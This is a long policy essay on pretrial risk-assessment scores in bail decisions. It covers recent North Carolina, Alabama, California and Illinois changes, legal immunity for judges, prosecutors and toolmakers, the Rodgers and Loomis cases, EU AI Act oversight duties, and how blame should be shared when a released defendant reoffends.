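The provision closest to Brown's case has not taken effect. It would require a judge to order an examination for involuntary psychiatric commitment if there were reasonable grounds to think a defendant dangerous to himself or others, or if a defendant charged with a violent offence had been under a commitment order in the previous three years. Under this provision, a magistrate might have sent Brown for an examination because of what he had told officers. Crumpler and Knopf (2026) reported that hospital leaders objected to receiving criminally charged patients in emergency departments.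 Legislators had already moved the start date from December 2025 to December 2026, and in July 2026 they postponed it again, to July 2028, according to the North Carolina General Assembly's *Improve IVC Process and Enhance Public Safety* (2026).

#### What the law does to risk scores

When police arrest someone who is already on pretrial release, the North Carolina General Assembly's bail statute, *GS 15A 533*, requires a judge to ask for a criminal history report and a "risk assessment, if available". The judge must consider the criminal history but doesn't have to consider the risk assessment. The history can include arrests that never led to a conviction, and those arrests add no points on the PSA.

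Mecklenburg County, which includes Charlotte, has used the PSA since 2014. MDRC's *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment* found that the county released more defendants after adopting the PSA and making other policy changes, with no increase in missed court dates or new charges. Judges there can still consider the score, but it now matters less in serious cases. A man with no criminal record who is charged with attempted murder scores very low, yet the judge must presume he should stay in jail. A judge who detains him may only be applying the statute, so a rise in North Carolina's override rate after December 2025 would be weak evidence that judges had lost confidence in the software.

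Many first decisions may not involve a score. In Wake County, which includes Raleigh, a steering committee recommended using the PSA at a defendant's first appearance in court, but only a "Magistrate Card" at the earlier hearing before a magistrate, according to the county's *Pretrial Reform Project*.

#### Support, objections and jail numbers

The North Carolina Sheriffs' Association supported the law. Eddie Caldwell, then its executive vice president, argued that people who had committed "heinous crimes" while on bond would now probably be in jail, according to ABC11's *NC law named for woman killed on train goes into effect*. Terry Johnson, the sheriff of Alamance County, complained about low bonds for people with long records and welcomed a higher standard for judges. Stein approved of making judges weigh criminal records but disliked the emphasis on cash bail, according to The Daily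 Signal's *North Carolina ‘Iryna’s Law’ Takes Effect, Cracking Down on Repeat Offenders*. Garry McFadden, the sheriff of Mecklenburg County, warned that his jail would fill up.

Mecklenburg's average jail population rose about 32%, from 1,530 in November 2025, the month before Iryna's Law took effect, to 2,016 the following June. Crumpler reports that pods built for 53 people held as many as 84, and that hundreds slept on platforms on the floor. Across the state, an average of 26 jails were over capacity in the first half of 2026, compared with 16 in 2025. Laissle (2026), in *New report links rising North Carolina jail populations to Iryna's Law*, reports that 38 were over capacity by November and that advocates blamed the law. Weston (2026), in *Greene County jail among the most overcrowded in North Carolina*, reports that the Southern Coalition for Social Justice, a civil rights organisation,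 identified five counties with jails at 153% to 178% of capacity.

The law is probably responsible for part of the increase, but nobody has established how much. On December 8, one week after the law took effect, McFadden said his jail already held more people than at any time since he became sheriff in 2018, Crumpler reported. Slow courts also keep people in jail longer, and in June 2026 about 1,430 sentenced people, or about 6% of the statewide jail population, were waiting in county jails because state prisons lacked space or staff. Iredell County's sheriff saw no significant rise after the law took effect, according to Corrections1. An official of the Sheriffs' Association told Crumpler in July that she knew of no formal analysis of the law's effect.

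The best evidence that the law had an effect is the number of people held without bond in Wake County's jail, because a presumption against release would increase that number. It rose from about 198 on the day the law took effect to 424 by April 21. Some of the additional 226 might otherwise have been in jail on a bond they could not afford, so the total jail population may have risen by less.

Measuring the effect on crime is harder. WSOC-TV's *Iryna's Law aimed to crack down on repeat offenders* (2026) looked at the 16 people with the most charges in Mecklenburg County in 2025, who had 145 in total. This method is likely to make the law look more effective than it is, because people chosen for an exceptionally bad year will tend to have fewer charges the next year even without a new law. The presumption of detention would also cover few of their charges. The man arrested most often had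 24 charges, 18 of them for drugs.

### Alabama: Aniah's Law

Alabama's constitution gives defendants a right to bail. Before 2022, the only exception was for capital cases with strong evidence of guilt, according to Ballotpedia's *Alabama Add to List of Non Bailable Offenses Amendment (May 2026)*. That year voters approved Aniah's Law, which added exceptions for 12 crimes, including murder, first-degree rape, first-degree robbery and aggravated child abuse. The law is named after Aniah Blanchard, a student killed in 2019. Ballotpedia (2025) reports that the man charged in her death had been free on bond after an arrest for kidnapping and attempted murder.

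The 2022 list covered first-degree kidnapping but omitted attempted murder. Voters added attempted murder on May 19, 2026, along with soliciting or conspiring to commit murder and shooting into an occupied building or vehicle. The amendment won 81.6% of the vote, according to Yellowhammer News' *Alabama amendments pass, voters expand Aniah’s Law and approve DA pay equity*. Legislators had approved it in their 2025 session, months before the October 2025 mass shooting in Montgomery that, according to the article, exposed the gap. A suspect charged with attempted murder in that shooting got out on bond, which gave supporters a strong argument for the amendment.

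Unlike Iryna's Law, this one widens judges' discretion. It allows but does not require them to deny bail for listed crimes. It does not require anyone to consult a risk tool, but a judge who sees a high score for someone charged with attempted murder can now order detention. Previously, the judge could only set conditions or a bail amount that the defendant might be unable to pay.

The mayors of Alabama's largest cities praised the amendment for giving courts "flexibility" to hold repeat violent offenders, according to 256 Today's *Big 10 Mayors praise Alabama voters after Aniah’s Law expansion passes*. But judges who grant bail for attempted murder can no longer tell critics that the constitution required it, as they could in 2025. If Albright is right about judges' fear of blame, some will detain people because they can, including people with low risk scores. Juries will also acquit some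 of the people detained, as happened with Varianna Parsons in Illinois.

Legislators in Tennessee and Indiana have also put constitutional amendments on their 2026 ballots that would let judges detain more people before trial. New Hampshire lowered the standard prosecutors must meet to deny bail, and officials there have cited rising jail populations as proof that the change is working, according to The Marshall Project's *Did the California Supreme Court Just Remake the State’s Bail System?*. The increase shows that judges are using the new power, but it is not evidence that crime has fallen.

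### The executive order and Illinois

In an August 2025 executive order against "cashless bail," President Donald Trump told the attorney general to list places that had largely ended cash bail for crimes that threaten public safety. He also told federal agencies to identify funding they could withhold from those places. The order does not change any state's bail law, so its effect depends on whether states need the money.

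The order concerns the form of release and has little to do with predicting who is dangerous. Darrell Brooks had paid cash bail before he drove into the Waukesha parade.

Illinois is an obvious target for criticism because its legislature voted in 2021 to abolish money bail. Supporters argued that a rich defendant should have no better chance of leaving jail than a poor one accused of the same crime. Judges there presume release unless prosecutors prove danger by clear and convincing evidence.

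Using a risk tool is optional, and the Circuit Court of Cook County said the tool's role was to help judges choose conditions of release. A score alone would rarely meet the standard for detention, because it reflects how often similar people offend. An Illinois prosecutor needs evidence about the particular defendant, such as threats or earlier attacks.

In May 2026, Illinois Republicans again called for changes to the law after a Chicago police officer was killed. The man accused of the shooting had been on electronic monitoring while awaiting trial in another case. The Republicans argued partly that Illinois should conform to Trump's order. Their proposals would create new ways to revoke release, or presume detention for people with violent convictions, but the Marshall Project found that they would not bring back money bail. These changes address the Republicans' complaint more directly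 than money bail, which would have freed anyone able to pay.

### California: a high score is not enough

In January 2021, Gerald Kowalczyk, a homeless man in San Mateo, California, bought a $7 cheeseburger with a credit card he had found on the ground. His lawyers say he changed his mind, asked for a refund and left without the food. Police arrested him on charges that included identity theft. He had more than 60 prior convictions and a long history of breaking release conditions, and an assessment put him in the highest risk category. A judge set bail at $75,000, which he could not pay, and revoked it when he asked for a lower amount.

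Kowalczyk spent six months in jail and pleaded no contest to a misdemeanour. His case was over before the California Supreme Court ruled on it on April 30, 2026, but the court used it to settle the law. It held unanimously that most defendants have a right to pretrial release and that judges cannot deny them this right by setting bail they can prove they cannot afford. To keep someone in jail before trial, prosecutors must show at a hearing that the case falls under one of the exceptions in the state constitution, most of which involve violent offences.

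Given Kowalczyk's record, his risk score may have been accurate, but it estimated only the chance of misconduct, not how much harm that misconduct would do. After the ruling, a high score can still help a judge choose conditions such as electronic monitoring, but it cannot bring a minor theft within the exceptions that allow detention.

Justice Joshua Groban wrote that the ruling ended the jailing of unconvicted people because of their finances. Joshua Martin, a prosecutor in San Mateo County, told the Marshall Project that his office would follow the ruling. He asked how judges should decide what a defendant can afford, and said prosecutors still worried about people who repeatedly miss court or violate protective orders. That worry is serious, because someone who keeps missing court on a minor charge may fall outside the exceptions, and supervision will not always work.

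An earlier ruling suggests that the new one may not change much. In 2021 the same court held, in Kenneth Humphrey's case, that judges could not use money bail to jail people simply for being poor. A 2024 report from the UCLA School of Law found no evidence that this had reduced bail amounts, the number of people in jail before trial or the time they spent there. Judges often set high bail and stated that they had considered what the defendant could pay. Kowalczyk's lawyers expect the new ruling to have more effect because it restricts detention itself, regardless of the bail amount.

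Five years after New York's bail reform began, a statewide analysis described by the Marshall Project found that judges were detaining far fewer people than they probably would have under the old practices. But when judges did set bail, it was often higher and harder to pay than before, and Black defendants often faced higher amounts than white defendants with the same charges.

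## Who can be held legally responsible for the decision?

In the United States, officials usually don't have to pay damages when a released defendant kills someone. Judges and prosecutors are immune from such claims over their work in a bail case, and counties and states also have strong protection. The mother of a man killed in New Jersey in 2017 sued the foundation behind the PSA instead and lost. A higher court can still reverse a judge's release order, and a judge can face discipline or lose an election. European courts that use risk software will have new legal duties, most of which start in December 2027.

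| Possible defendant | Usual American rule on damages | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | Immune for judicial acts | Acts outside the judge's role, or with no jurisdiction at all |
| Pretrial agency | Often immune for advice to the court | Careless supervision, in some states |
| Prosecutor | Immune for arguments in court | Other work, such as statements to the press |
| County or state | No general duty to protect people from private violence | State laws that allow claims for negligence |
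| Maker of the tool | Not liable in the New Jersey case | Courts elsewhere could decide differently |

### The judge

Judicial immunity prevents anyone from suing a judge for damages over a judicial act. The leading case involved a decision much harder to defend than most bail orders. In July 1971 an Indiana mother asked Judge Harold Stump to approve the sterilisation of her 15-year-old daughter, Linda Spitler, who she said had an intellectual disability. Stump approved it the same day without holding a hearing, notifying Linda or appointing anyone to represent her. Doctors operated a week later, after telling Linda they would remove her appendix. She learned the truth about two years later, when she had married and could not become pregnant.

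In *Stump v. Sparkman* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled five to three that a judge was immune from a woman's lawsuit over his decision. A judge keeps this immunity even after a mistake, a serious procedural error or a malicious decision. The judge loses it if the act was not judicial or was done in the "clear absence of all jurisdiction". An act is judicial if judges normally do such things and the people involved were dealing with the judge as a judge. A bail order is plainly a judicial act, and judges who handle bail have jurisdiction over it.

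The Supreme Court applied the same limits in *Mireles v. Waco* (1991). A lawyer sued a judge for $350,000, alleging that the judge had ordered police to use excessive force to bring him to the courtroom. The Court held that the judge was immune. Judges lose that immunity only for nonjudicial actions, such as personnel decisions, or for acting without any jurisdiction.

Michael McCarthy's release of Isreal Moseby in Pittsburgh comes closer to that second limit than an ordinary bail order does, because McCarthy sat in the Orphans' division. Nahmod Law (2025) gives the example of a probate judge who could be sued for convicting someone of a crime, because the judge has no power over criminal cases. But Pennsylvania law gives every division of a county's main trial court the jurisdiction of the whole court, so McCarthy would very probably be immune. Judges are also immune when their jurisdiction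 is merely debatable.

The Supreme Court had justified immunity in 1872 on the ground that judges should be free to act on their own convictions "without apprehension of personal consequences". Judges decide disputes that at least one side will lose, often on conflicting evidence, and without immunity the losing side would often sue them. In *Stump*, the court accepted that immunity is sometimes unfair to the people harmed, but held that tragic consequences do not remove it.

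Judicial immunity covers both releases and detentions. Neither the family of someone killed by a released defendant nor Varianna Parsons, who spent 170 days in jail before her acquittal, could recover damages from the judge. If only the victims of released defendants could sue, judges would have another reason to detain people. Immunity prevents this, but it doesn't correct the imbalance in blame that Albright described.

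Judicial immunity does not protect a judge from prosecution. In Pennsylvania's "kids for cash" scandal, Mark Ciavarella went to prison after taking money connected with private juvenile jails while sending children to them. A federal judge held him immune from damages for his courtroom decisions, but not for what he did outside the courtroom to further the scheme.

#### Appeal, discipline and the voters

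A release order can be appealed or reviewed, and Nahmod Law describes appeal as the ordinary remedy for a judge's mistake. This remedy can prevent harm from a dangerous release only if the prosecutor objects and another judge acts quickly enough. Edward French died five days after Lamonte Mims's release, and both defendants in Xander Orenstein's lenient overrides missed their review hearings. An appeal can return a defendant to jail but does not compensate anyone who has already been hurt.

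Every state has a body that investigates complaints against judges. Sanctions range from a private warning to suspension or removal, and the state's highest court often has the final say. A chief judge can also reassign a judge without a finding of misconduct, as Allegheny County's president judge did with Orenstein.

A mistaken prediction is normally not misconduct. Under the American Bar Association's model code of judicial conduct, which most states have adapted, good-faith errors of fact or law do not violate the rule on applying the law fairly. A judge may also have made no error when a released defendant reoffends. At the Harris County rates, a judge who releases ten defendants with the PSA's violence flag should expect one of them to be arrested for violence, even if she has judged each one's risk correctly. Disciplining her for that arrest, but not a colleague who took the same risks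 without an arrest, would punish her for bad luck.

Misconduct concerns how a judge reached the decision. Taking a bribe would count, and so could discussing the case privately with one side or repeatedly refusing to apply a law the judge disliked. The model code also forbids judges to be swayed by public clamour or fear of criticism. Judges who became stricter just before an election may have broken that rule, but a commission would struggle to prove it from any single case.

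Voters do not have to apply these standards, and can remove a judge in an election or a recall over one release, however reasonable it was at the time. Legislators are supposed to need more than disagreement with a ruling to impeach a judge, but impeachment is a political process. The demands for Orenstein's removal began with a decision that followed official advice.

### The pretrial agency

An agency's staff may calculate the score, add their own advice and supervise the defendant after release. The law treats advice and supervision differently.

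Federal courts have often extended judges' absolute immunity to probation officers who write reports for them. Otherwise, people who could not sue the judge would sue the judge's advisers, who would then start protecting themselves. But in *Antoine v. Byers & Anderson* (1993), the Supreme Court denied absolute immunity to a court reporter who had failed to produce a transcript, because recording what people say in court does not call for the kind of judgement that immunity protects.

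A staff member who counts a defendant's past days in jail, as someone did for Mims, is arguably doing a similar job, because the PSA's scoring manual leaves little room for discretion. Even so, a family that sued over a miscount would have trouble winning. Carelessness is not enough for a federal civil rights claim, so the family would have to sue under state law and overcome its immunities. They would also have to prove that a correct score would have changed the judge's decision, which is unclear in Mims's case.

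Supervision after release carries a greater legal risk in some places. In *Hertog v. City of Seattle* (1999), a man who was on both probation and pretrial release raped a six-year-old girl. Washington's Supreme Court allowed claims against the city and the county to proceed, holding that the counsellors supervising him had a duty to take reasonable care to protect others from dangers they could foresee. The claims concerned how staff used, or failed to use, their powers after his release, not the judge's decision to release him.

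The technician's failure to report Constantin Beldie's GPS violation was of this kind. Illinois has its own immunity rules, so a claim there might still fail. Washington's approach seems sensible, because a duty to report violations gives staff no reason to recommend detaining more people. But the duty could make an agency reluctant to take on high-risk defendants.

### The prosecutor

Prosecutors influence bail by what they ask for and whether they object. In New Jersey, a judge can order detention only if the prosecutor has asked for it.

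Under *Imbler v. Pachtman* (1976), prosecutors are absolutely immune from federal damages claims over their work as advocates, and lower courts have applied that immunity to bail hearings. The Supreme Court feared that the threat of lawsuits would affect which cases prosecutors brought and how they argued them. The immunity would cover a prosecutor who requested bail without reading the risk assessment, as happened in Darrell Brooks's case.

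Prosecutors' immunity is weaker when they advise the police during an investigation or speak to journalists. A state bar can also discipline them for dishonesty or neglect, and most chief prosecutors must stand for election. An elected prosecutor therefore has a reason to request detention, because if the judge then releases the defendant, the blame falls on the judge.

### The county or state

In *Martinez v. California* (1980), the Supreme Court rejected a claim similar to one a family might bring by arguing that the government caused a death by adopting a lenient cut-off or releasing someone it knew to be dangerous. A parolee had murdered a 15-year-old girl five months after his release. The court upheld as constitutional a California law that gave officials immunity for parole decisions. It also rejected the federal claim against the officials because the parolee was not acting for the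 state, the girl had faced no special danger that distinguished her from the rest of the public, and her death was too remote from the parole decision.

The gap in many bail cases is shorter, sometimes only days, which would weaken the argument about remoteness but not the others. A family could try to show that the defendant threatened one particular person, as Beldie was alleged to have done. But in *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), officials knew that a Wisconsin child was in danger from his father, who later beat him severely. The court still held that the Constitution does not generally require the government to protect people from private violence. There are exceptions for people in custody and, in most federal appeals courts, for dangers that officials created.

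A state cannot be sued for damages under the main federal civil rights law, and a county is liable under it only for its own policies or customs, not simply because an employee made a mistake. A bail cut-off could count as a policy, but the family would still have to overcome *DeShaney*.

A claim has a better chance under state law. Many states have partly given up their immunity from negligence claims. They have kept it for discretionary decisions, such as choosing a policy or granting release, so that courts do not use damages claims to second-guess choices about public risk. Families can also sue the killer, who rarely has much money, or apply to the state's compensation fund for crime victims, which pays limited amounts without proof of fault.

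### The maker of the tool: the New Jersey lawsuit

New Jersey replaced most money bail with risk-based decisions in January 2017 and adopted the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), developed by what was then the Laura and John Arnold Foundation. According to the complaint in *Rodgers v. Laura and John Arnold Foundation*, filed in federal court in New Jersey, state police arrested Jules Black on April 5 of that year for possessing a firearm as a convicted felon. The next day, a court released him without money bail. The complaint attributed his release to a low PSA score. Three days later, Black allegedly murdered Christian Rodgers, who was 26.

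His mother, June Rodgers, sued the foundation and Anne Milgram, its former vice president of criminal justice, but not the judge. She also sued Governor Chris Christie and Christopher Porrino, the state's attorney general, but they were later dropped from the case.

Her main claim relied on New Jersey's product liability law, under which the maker of a defective product can be liable even if it was not careless. She argued that the PSA was badly designed because it left out warning signs such as gun possession and sex crimes. She was right about gun possession, which does not in itself add points.

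Judge Joseph Rodriguez dismissed the case before trial in June 2019. He held that the PSA was not a product because it was not a physical object or comparable to one, and because the foundation did not distribute it commercially. He described it as information and recommendations, which the First Amendment protects as speech. Rodgers had cited two rulings from other federal appeals courts as signs that the law was moving toward liability for technology, but both concerned security failures at banks and payment companies rather than product liability.

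Rodriguez added that the claim would have failed anyway, because Rodgers had not plausibly shown that the PSA caused the death. New Jersey judges must consider information besides the score and have "complete discretion" to reject the recommendation. On this view, the PSA's lack of a gun factor did not matter much, since the judge could see that Black was charged with possessing a gun.

In *June Rodgers v. Christopher Christie* (2020), the Third Circuit upheld the dismissal. New Jersey's law does not define "product", so the court had to predict how the state's Supreme Court would define it. Both sides accepted a definition from the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law. The definition covers physical goods distributed commercially, and other things, such as electricity, if their distribution and use are similar enough. An older version lists cars, tyres and insecticide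 among its examples. The Third Circuit held that a formula for estimating risk was not remotely like these.

Rodgers replied that the PSA made New Jersey's release system unsafe. The court answered that the law covers defective products, "not … anything that causes harm". She also lost the right to contest the finding that the PSA was not distributed commercially, because she had not challenged it. The appeals court did not decide whether the PSA had caused the death.

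#### How far the ruling reaches

Arnold Ventures' *Federal Lawsuit Challenging New Jersey Bail Reform Dismissed* (2019) quoted Rodriguez's statement that the PSA "merely informs" the judge's decision. That is a convenient defence for a toolmaker, but it is mostly fair for the PSA, which is a published points table that judges consult when making their own decision.

The argument about causation is less convincing as a general rule, because advice can influence a judge who is free to reject it. Kentucky's lenient recommendations changed bail decisions even when the defendant was obviously low-risk, while the PSA made little difference in Dane County. Whether a recommendation influenced a particular release is a question of fact. A family would need evidence that the judge would have detained the defendant if the score had been higher, and few judges will provide that evidence.

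The Third Circuit's opinion is not binding precedent, and it applies one state's law to a tool that a charity gave away. A company that sells risk software, as the maker of COMPAS does, could not argue that its tool wasn't distributed commercially. A coding error that produced the wrong score might also look more like a product defect than the PSA's choice of factors does.

Some later lawsuits against software companies have gone further. In May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a teenager's suicide to proceed against the maker of a chatbot app, but only for defects in the app's design, not for the ideas it expressed. That company offered its app directly to consumers, however, while risk assessment software informs a decision made by a judge.

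The toolmaker can point to the judge's power to override the recommendation, and the judge cannot be sued for how she uses that power. There is a good reason for each rule, but together they leave a family like Rodgers's with almost nobody to sue.

### How much weight can a judge give the advice?

The best-known American ruling on this question is *State v. Loomis*, a sentencing case that the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. Police linked Eric Loomis to a car used in a drive-by shooting in La Crosse. He denied involvement in the shooting but pleaded guilty to fleeing from an officer and driving the car without its owner's consent. His pre-sentence report included COMPAS scores that rated him high-risk, and the judge mentioned them when sentencing him to six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

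Loomis argued that the use of COMPAS scores in his sentencing violated his right to due process. He could not check the accuracy of the scores because the company kept its formula secret. The scores described groups of people rather than him, and they took account of his sex. The court upheld the sentence, partly because the judge had given other reasons that would have supported it without COMPAS.

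The court also restricted how judges may use the scores. A Wisconsin judge may not use COMPAS to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, or treat the score as the determining factor in whether a person can live safely in the community. The judge must explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Reports with COMPAS scores must carry warnings, including that the formula is secret and that some studies have raised concerns about its treatment of minority offenders.

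These warnings may not achieve much, because a judge who reads that a tool might be biased does not learn how large the error is or whether this defendant's score is too high. The duty to give independent reasons is more useful, although a judge who was mainly influenced by the score could usually find something else in the file to cite. *Loomis* does establish that a software recommendation is not a sufficient legal reason for a sentence.

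New Jersey's bail law requires judges to explain, in the document authorising release, any decision on release or conditions that goes against the recommendation. A judge who detains someone must give written findings and reasons whether or not detention was recommended. An order releasing the defendant on the recommended conditions is therefore the easiest to write.

#### Does this make following the software safer?

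Requiring judges to explain in writing why they depart from the software's recommendation probably discourages leniency a little. Suppose the software recommends weekly check-ins and a judge orders monthly ones. If the defendant then kills someone, reporters and political opponents can quote her explanation, which will look naive even if it was sensible. A judge who ordered weekly check-ins would have no explanation to defend. The rule also discourages conditions stricter than the recommendation, so it pushes judges toward the software's advice. Whether more or fewer people end up under strict conditions depends on where the state has set its cut-offs.

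Requiring judges to give a reason for an override may do little to deter them. Kentucky required one, though a few words were enough, and the typical judge still rejected most lenient recommendations. Detailed reasons would take more effort to write, so requiring them might deter more overrides, including good ones.

Giving no reasons is not always safer for the judge. Some people blame judges for relying on software, and a judge who followed a recommendation without recording her own reasons has less to show them. On appeal, a higher court can also assess an explained override more easily than an unexplained decision to follow the software.

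In *Loomis*, the Wisconsin court was worried about judges who defer to a score without thinking, while New Jersey's legislature wrote its rule for judges who ignore a recommendation without a good reason. The evidence from bail courts suggests that ignoring recommendations is at least as common as deferring to them without thinking. But legislators who require reasons only for overrides are assuming that the recommendation is the right starting point, and in Dane County the tool's recommendations were wrong more often than the judge's decisions.

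### Europe: duties for courts and toolmakers

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates software according to its use. It bans a few uses and imposes duties on others that it classes as high-risk. Each country's own law still determines who can sue a judge.

One ban might seem to cover bail software. The text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5* prohibits using AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime "based solely on" profiling or personality traits. The European Commission's *Recital 42* bases this ban on the presumption of innocence and gives examples of traits that should not be enough on their own, such as nationality, debts or type of car.

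The ban does not apply to software that supports a human assessment already based on verifiable facts linked to a crime, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains. It therefore usually won't cover a tool used after an arrest. The European Commission's *Law Enforcement* guidance gives the example of a score for young suspects in police detention, which officials consider together with other information.

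The Act instead treats such tools as high-risk, because *Annex III*, its list of high-risk uses, includes assessing the risk that someone will offend or reoffend. Annex III mentions law enforcement authorities and those acting for them, not courts, but the Commission's guidance expressly includes software that criminal courts use to estimate reoffending. The Act exempts some minor tasks, such as checking whether a probation officer has filled in every field of a form, but a tool that profiles a person cannot use that exemption.

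A separate entry covers software that helps judges research facts or apply the law. According to the European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes*, this category includes a program that drafts judgments but not one that only transcribes hearings. The Commission's views on classification are not binding, but Jones Day expects national regulators to treat its May 2026 draft guidelines as a benchmark (*Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk*, 2026).

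The Act might not apply to a simple points table. It defines an AI system partly by its ability to infer how to produce its outputs, and it is not meant to cover software that only carries out rules written by people. The PSA's weights came from statistical analysis, but the finished tool only adds up fixed points, so lawyers could argue either way. The answer matters because Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that most risk tools now in use rely on traditional statistics.

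#### What human oversight must include

The maker of a high-risk system must design it so that people can supervise it effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, supervisors must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice malfunctions and interpret its results correctly. They must be able to disregard or reverse a result in a particular case, and to stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a computer's output.

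The court or agency using the system has duties of its own. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires it to assign people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support to oversee the system. It must also monitor the system, keep automatic logs for at least six months and report serious incidents. It must generally tell people when it uses such a system in decisions about them, though separate rules apply to law enforcement. Several of the Pennsylvania judges whom Pruss interviewed could not find the recommendation on the form, so under these rules a court in that position would need to give its judges more training or support.

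These rules protect a judge's power to override, but they do not require anyone to check whether overrides improve decisions. The law specifically addresses the risk of trusting software too much, but not the risk of trusting it too little. Logs could help researchers study both problems if courts also recorded the judge's decision and what happened afterwards.

The European Commission's *Article 86* lets people subject to a decision based on a high-risk system ask for an explanation of the software's role and the main elements of the decision. A detained defendant could therefore ask for one, but the family of a released defendant's victim apparently could not. The right applies to decisions made "on the basis of" the software's output, so a judge may owe this explanation when following a recommendation to detain but not when rejecting the software's advice. That is close to the reverse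 of New Jersey's rule, though European judges generally have to justify detention under other laws.

#### When the duties apply

The ban on predicting crime from profiling alone has applied since February 2, 2025. The high-risk duties were due in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. For the uses listed in Annex III, including assessing the risk of reoffending, the rules on oversight and on courts and agencies now apply from December 2, 2027. The right to an explanation is in another part of the Act, but it depends on the high-risk classification, so people probably can't rely on it before then either.

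The Act will generally cover systems already in use by that date only if their design changes significantly. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even without such a change. A European court could therefore install a risk tool in 2027 and have until then to meet the oversight rules.

Europe is also changing its law on defective products through a 2024 directive that expressly treats software as a product and applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026. A European family in June Rodgers's position would not lose merely because a formula is not a physical object. They would still have to show that the tool was defective and that the defect caused the death, and the directive might not cover a free tool developed outside any commercial activity.

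## How should responsibility be shared and decisions reviewed?

Judges should answer for how they used the information they had, since a killing by a released defendant does not prove that the decision was bad. Whoever set the software's cut-off should answer for the risk it allowed, and the court should answer for an incomplete file or a rushed hearing. To divide responsibility this way, reviewers need to know what the judge knew. When New Hampshire officials reviewed a release that ended in a killing in 2025, they found that nobody had recorded the first bail hearing.

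### A bad outcome can follow a good decision

Suppose 1 in 100 released defendants is later arrested for a serious violent crime. A court that releases 10,000 people should expect about 100 such arrests, even if its judges follow every recommendation and the software's forecasts are exactly right.

Suppose that 50 equally skilled judges each release 200 of those people. The average is two arrests per judge, but by chance alone about seven judges will have none and two or three will have five or more. If a newspaper ranked the judges by arrests, some would look reckless even though they all decided equally well.

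Real rates can be this low. In the Circuit Court of Cook County's *Criticism about Bail Reform and the Use of Electronic Monitoring*, the chief judge reported that in felony cases filed from October 2017 to the end of 2020, prosecutors charged fewer than 1% of released defendants with a new violent offence. Judges released only 16% of the people accused of murder, attempted murder or reckless homicide, presumably the ones who seemed safest. Of those 181 people, two faced a new violent charge. The chief judge was defending his own court, and some other places have reported higher rates of violent rearrest.

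People find it hard to judge a decision separately from its result, a tendency psychologists call outcome bias. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated a 1988 experiment by Baron and Hershey with 692 participants. Participants read about a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. An operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. In one version, his doctor decided to go ahead. Some participants read that the operation had succeeded and others that it had failed, and they rated the decision from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct).

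Participants rated the doctor's decision 1.81 on average after a success and 0.45 after a failure, although the odds were the same. Even participants who said outcomes should not count gave lower ratings after a failure. So the outcome may still influence reviewers who are told to ignore it.

Most participants in the experiment thought the outcome *should* count in judging a decision. That can be reasonable when nobody knows what the decision-maker knew, because a bad outcome is then some evidence of a mistake. But these participants already knew the risk, so the outcome gave them no such evidence. A killing is a good reason to review the judge's file, but reviewers should conclude that the judge made a mistake only if they find one there.

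#### Moral luck

Philosophers ask whether people can deserve more blame for results they did not control, a problem Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel named "moral luck" in the 1970s. If two judges take the same care in releasing defendants with identical files, one defendant may return to court while the other kills someone. If people are to blame only for what they control, the judges are equally blameworthy. Yet most people would feel differently about them, and criminal law usually punishes murder more severely than attempted murder, even if the only difference was the attacker's aim.

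Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel a kind of regret that a bystander does not, and we would think less of him if he felt nothing, but that does not make him guilty. The same can be true of a careful judge. Ronald Kessler told a reporter he was sorry he had been wrong about Ricky Lee Lewis. A judge in that position may owe the victim an explanation without deserving punishment, because discipline should depend on the quality of the decision.

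### Who should answer for what

A judge's power to detain a defendant is a good reason to make her explain a release, but it does not show that the release was wrong. She could also have detained any of the 9,900 people in the example whom police never arrested for a serious violent crime. Many critics still hold her fully responsible when a defendant reoffends, because she chose not to detain that person.

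The case for blaming the judge is strongest when she released the defendant against the software's recommendation. She replaced the software's forecast with her own, so she should have a reason based on the file or the hearing. A judge who follows a recommendation to release can also be at fault if she overlooks an obvious danger. If judges are fully responsible for releases because they had a choice, they are also fully responsible for needless detentions, though critics rarely hold them to account for those.

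When a judge follows the recommendation and nothing in the file contradicts it, more of the responsibility belongs to the people who chose the cut-off. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 defendants would be arrested for serious violence if all were released, and that the software can identify 1,000 who are each three times as likely as the others to be arrested for it. Detaining all 1,000 would prevent about 25 of the 100 arrests, but it would also jail about 975 people who would not have been arrested for such a crime. A legislature could defend either detaining or releasing this group, but it should not choose release and then blame a judge for one of the 25 arrests. It could publish the expected number of arrests before the policy took effect, so that voters knew what it had accepted.

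This argument can't excuse a judge who ignored a threat in the file, because policymakers who choose a cut-off accept a total without knowing anything about the individual defendants. It can also be hard to say who chose the cut-off when several agencies wrote the framework together, as in San Francisco.

#### Missing lawyers and missing information

Sometimes the judge has only bad options. Leein Hinkley was on probation after a prison sentence for domestic violence when he was jailed on a new assault charge. He had spent two weeks in jail without a lawyer when, in June 2024, Maine judge Sarah Churchill cited his constitutional right to one, lifted his probation hold and cut his bail from $5,000 to $1,500. Within days he allegedly attacked a woman and her friend and set a fire that killed someone, and police shot him dead, according to the ABA Journal's *Judge who cut bail for man linked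 to later fatal arson*.

Two police organisations blamed Churchill. Maine's courts replied that blaming the court obscured the real problem, a shortage of lawyers willing to defend people who cannot pay. A state commission is responsible for finding those lawyers. The courts had an obvious interest in saying this, but the shortage was real. The American Civil Liberties Union of Maine had counted 633 people without a lawyer that May, up from 106 six months earlier.

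The lawyer shortage doesn't settle whether Churchill chose the right terms for a man with Hinkley's record. But the legislature and the commission could have spared her the choice between releasing a man accused of violence and jailing him without a lawyer.

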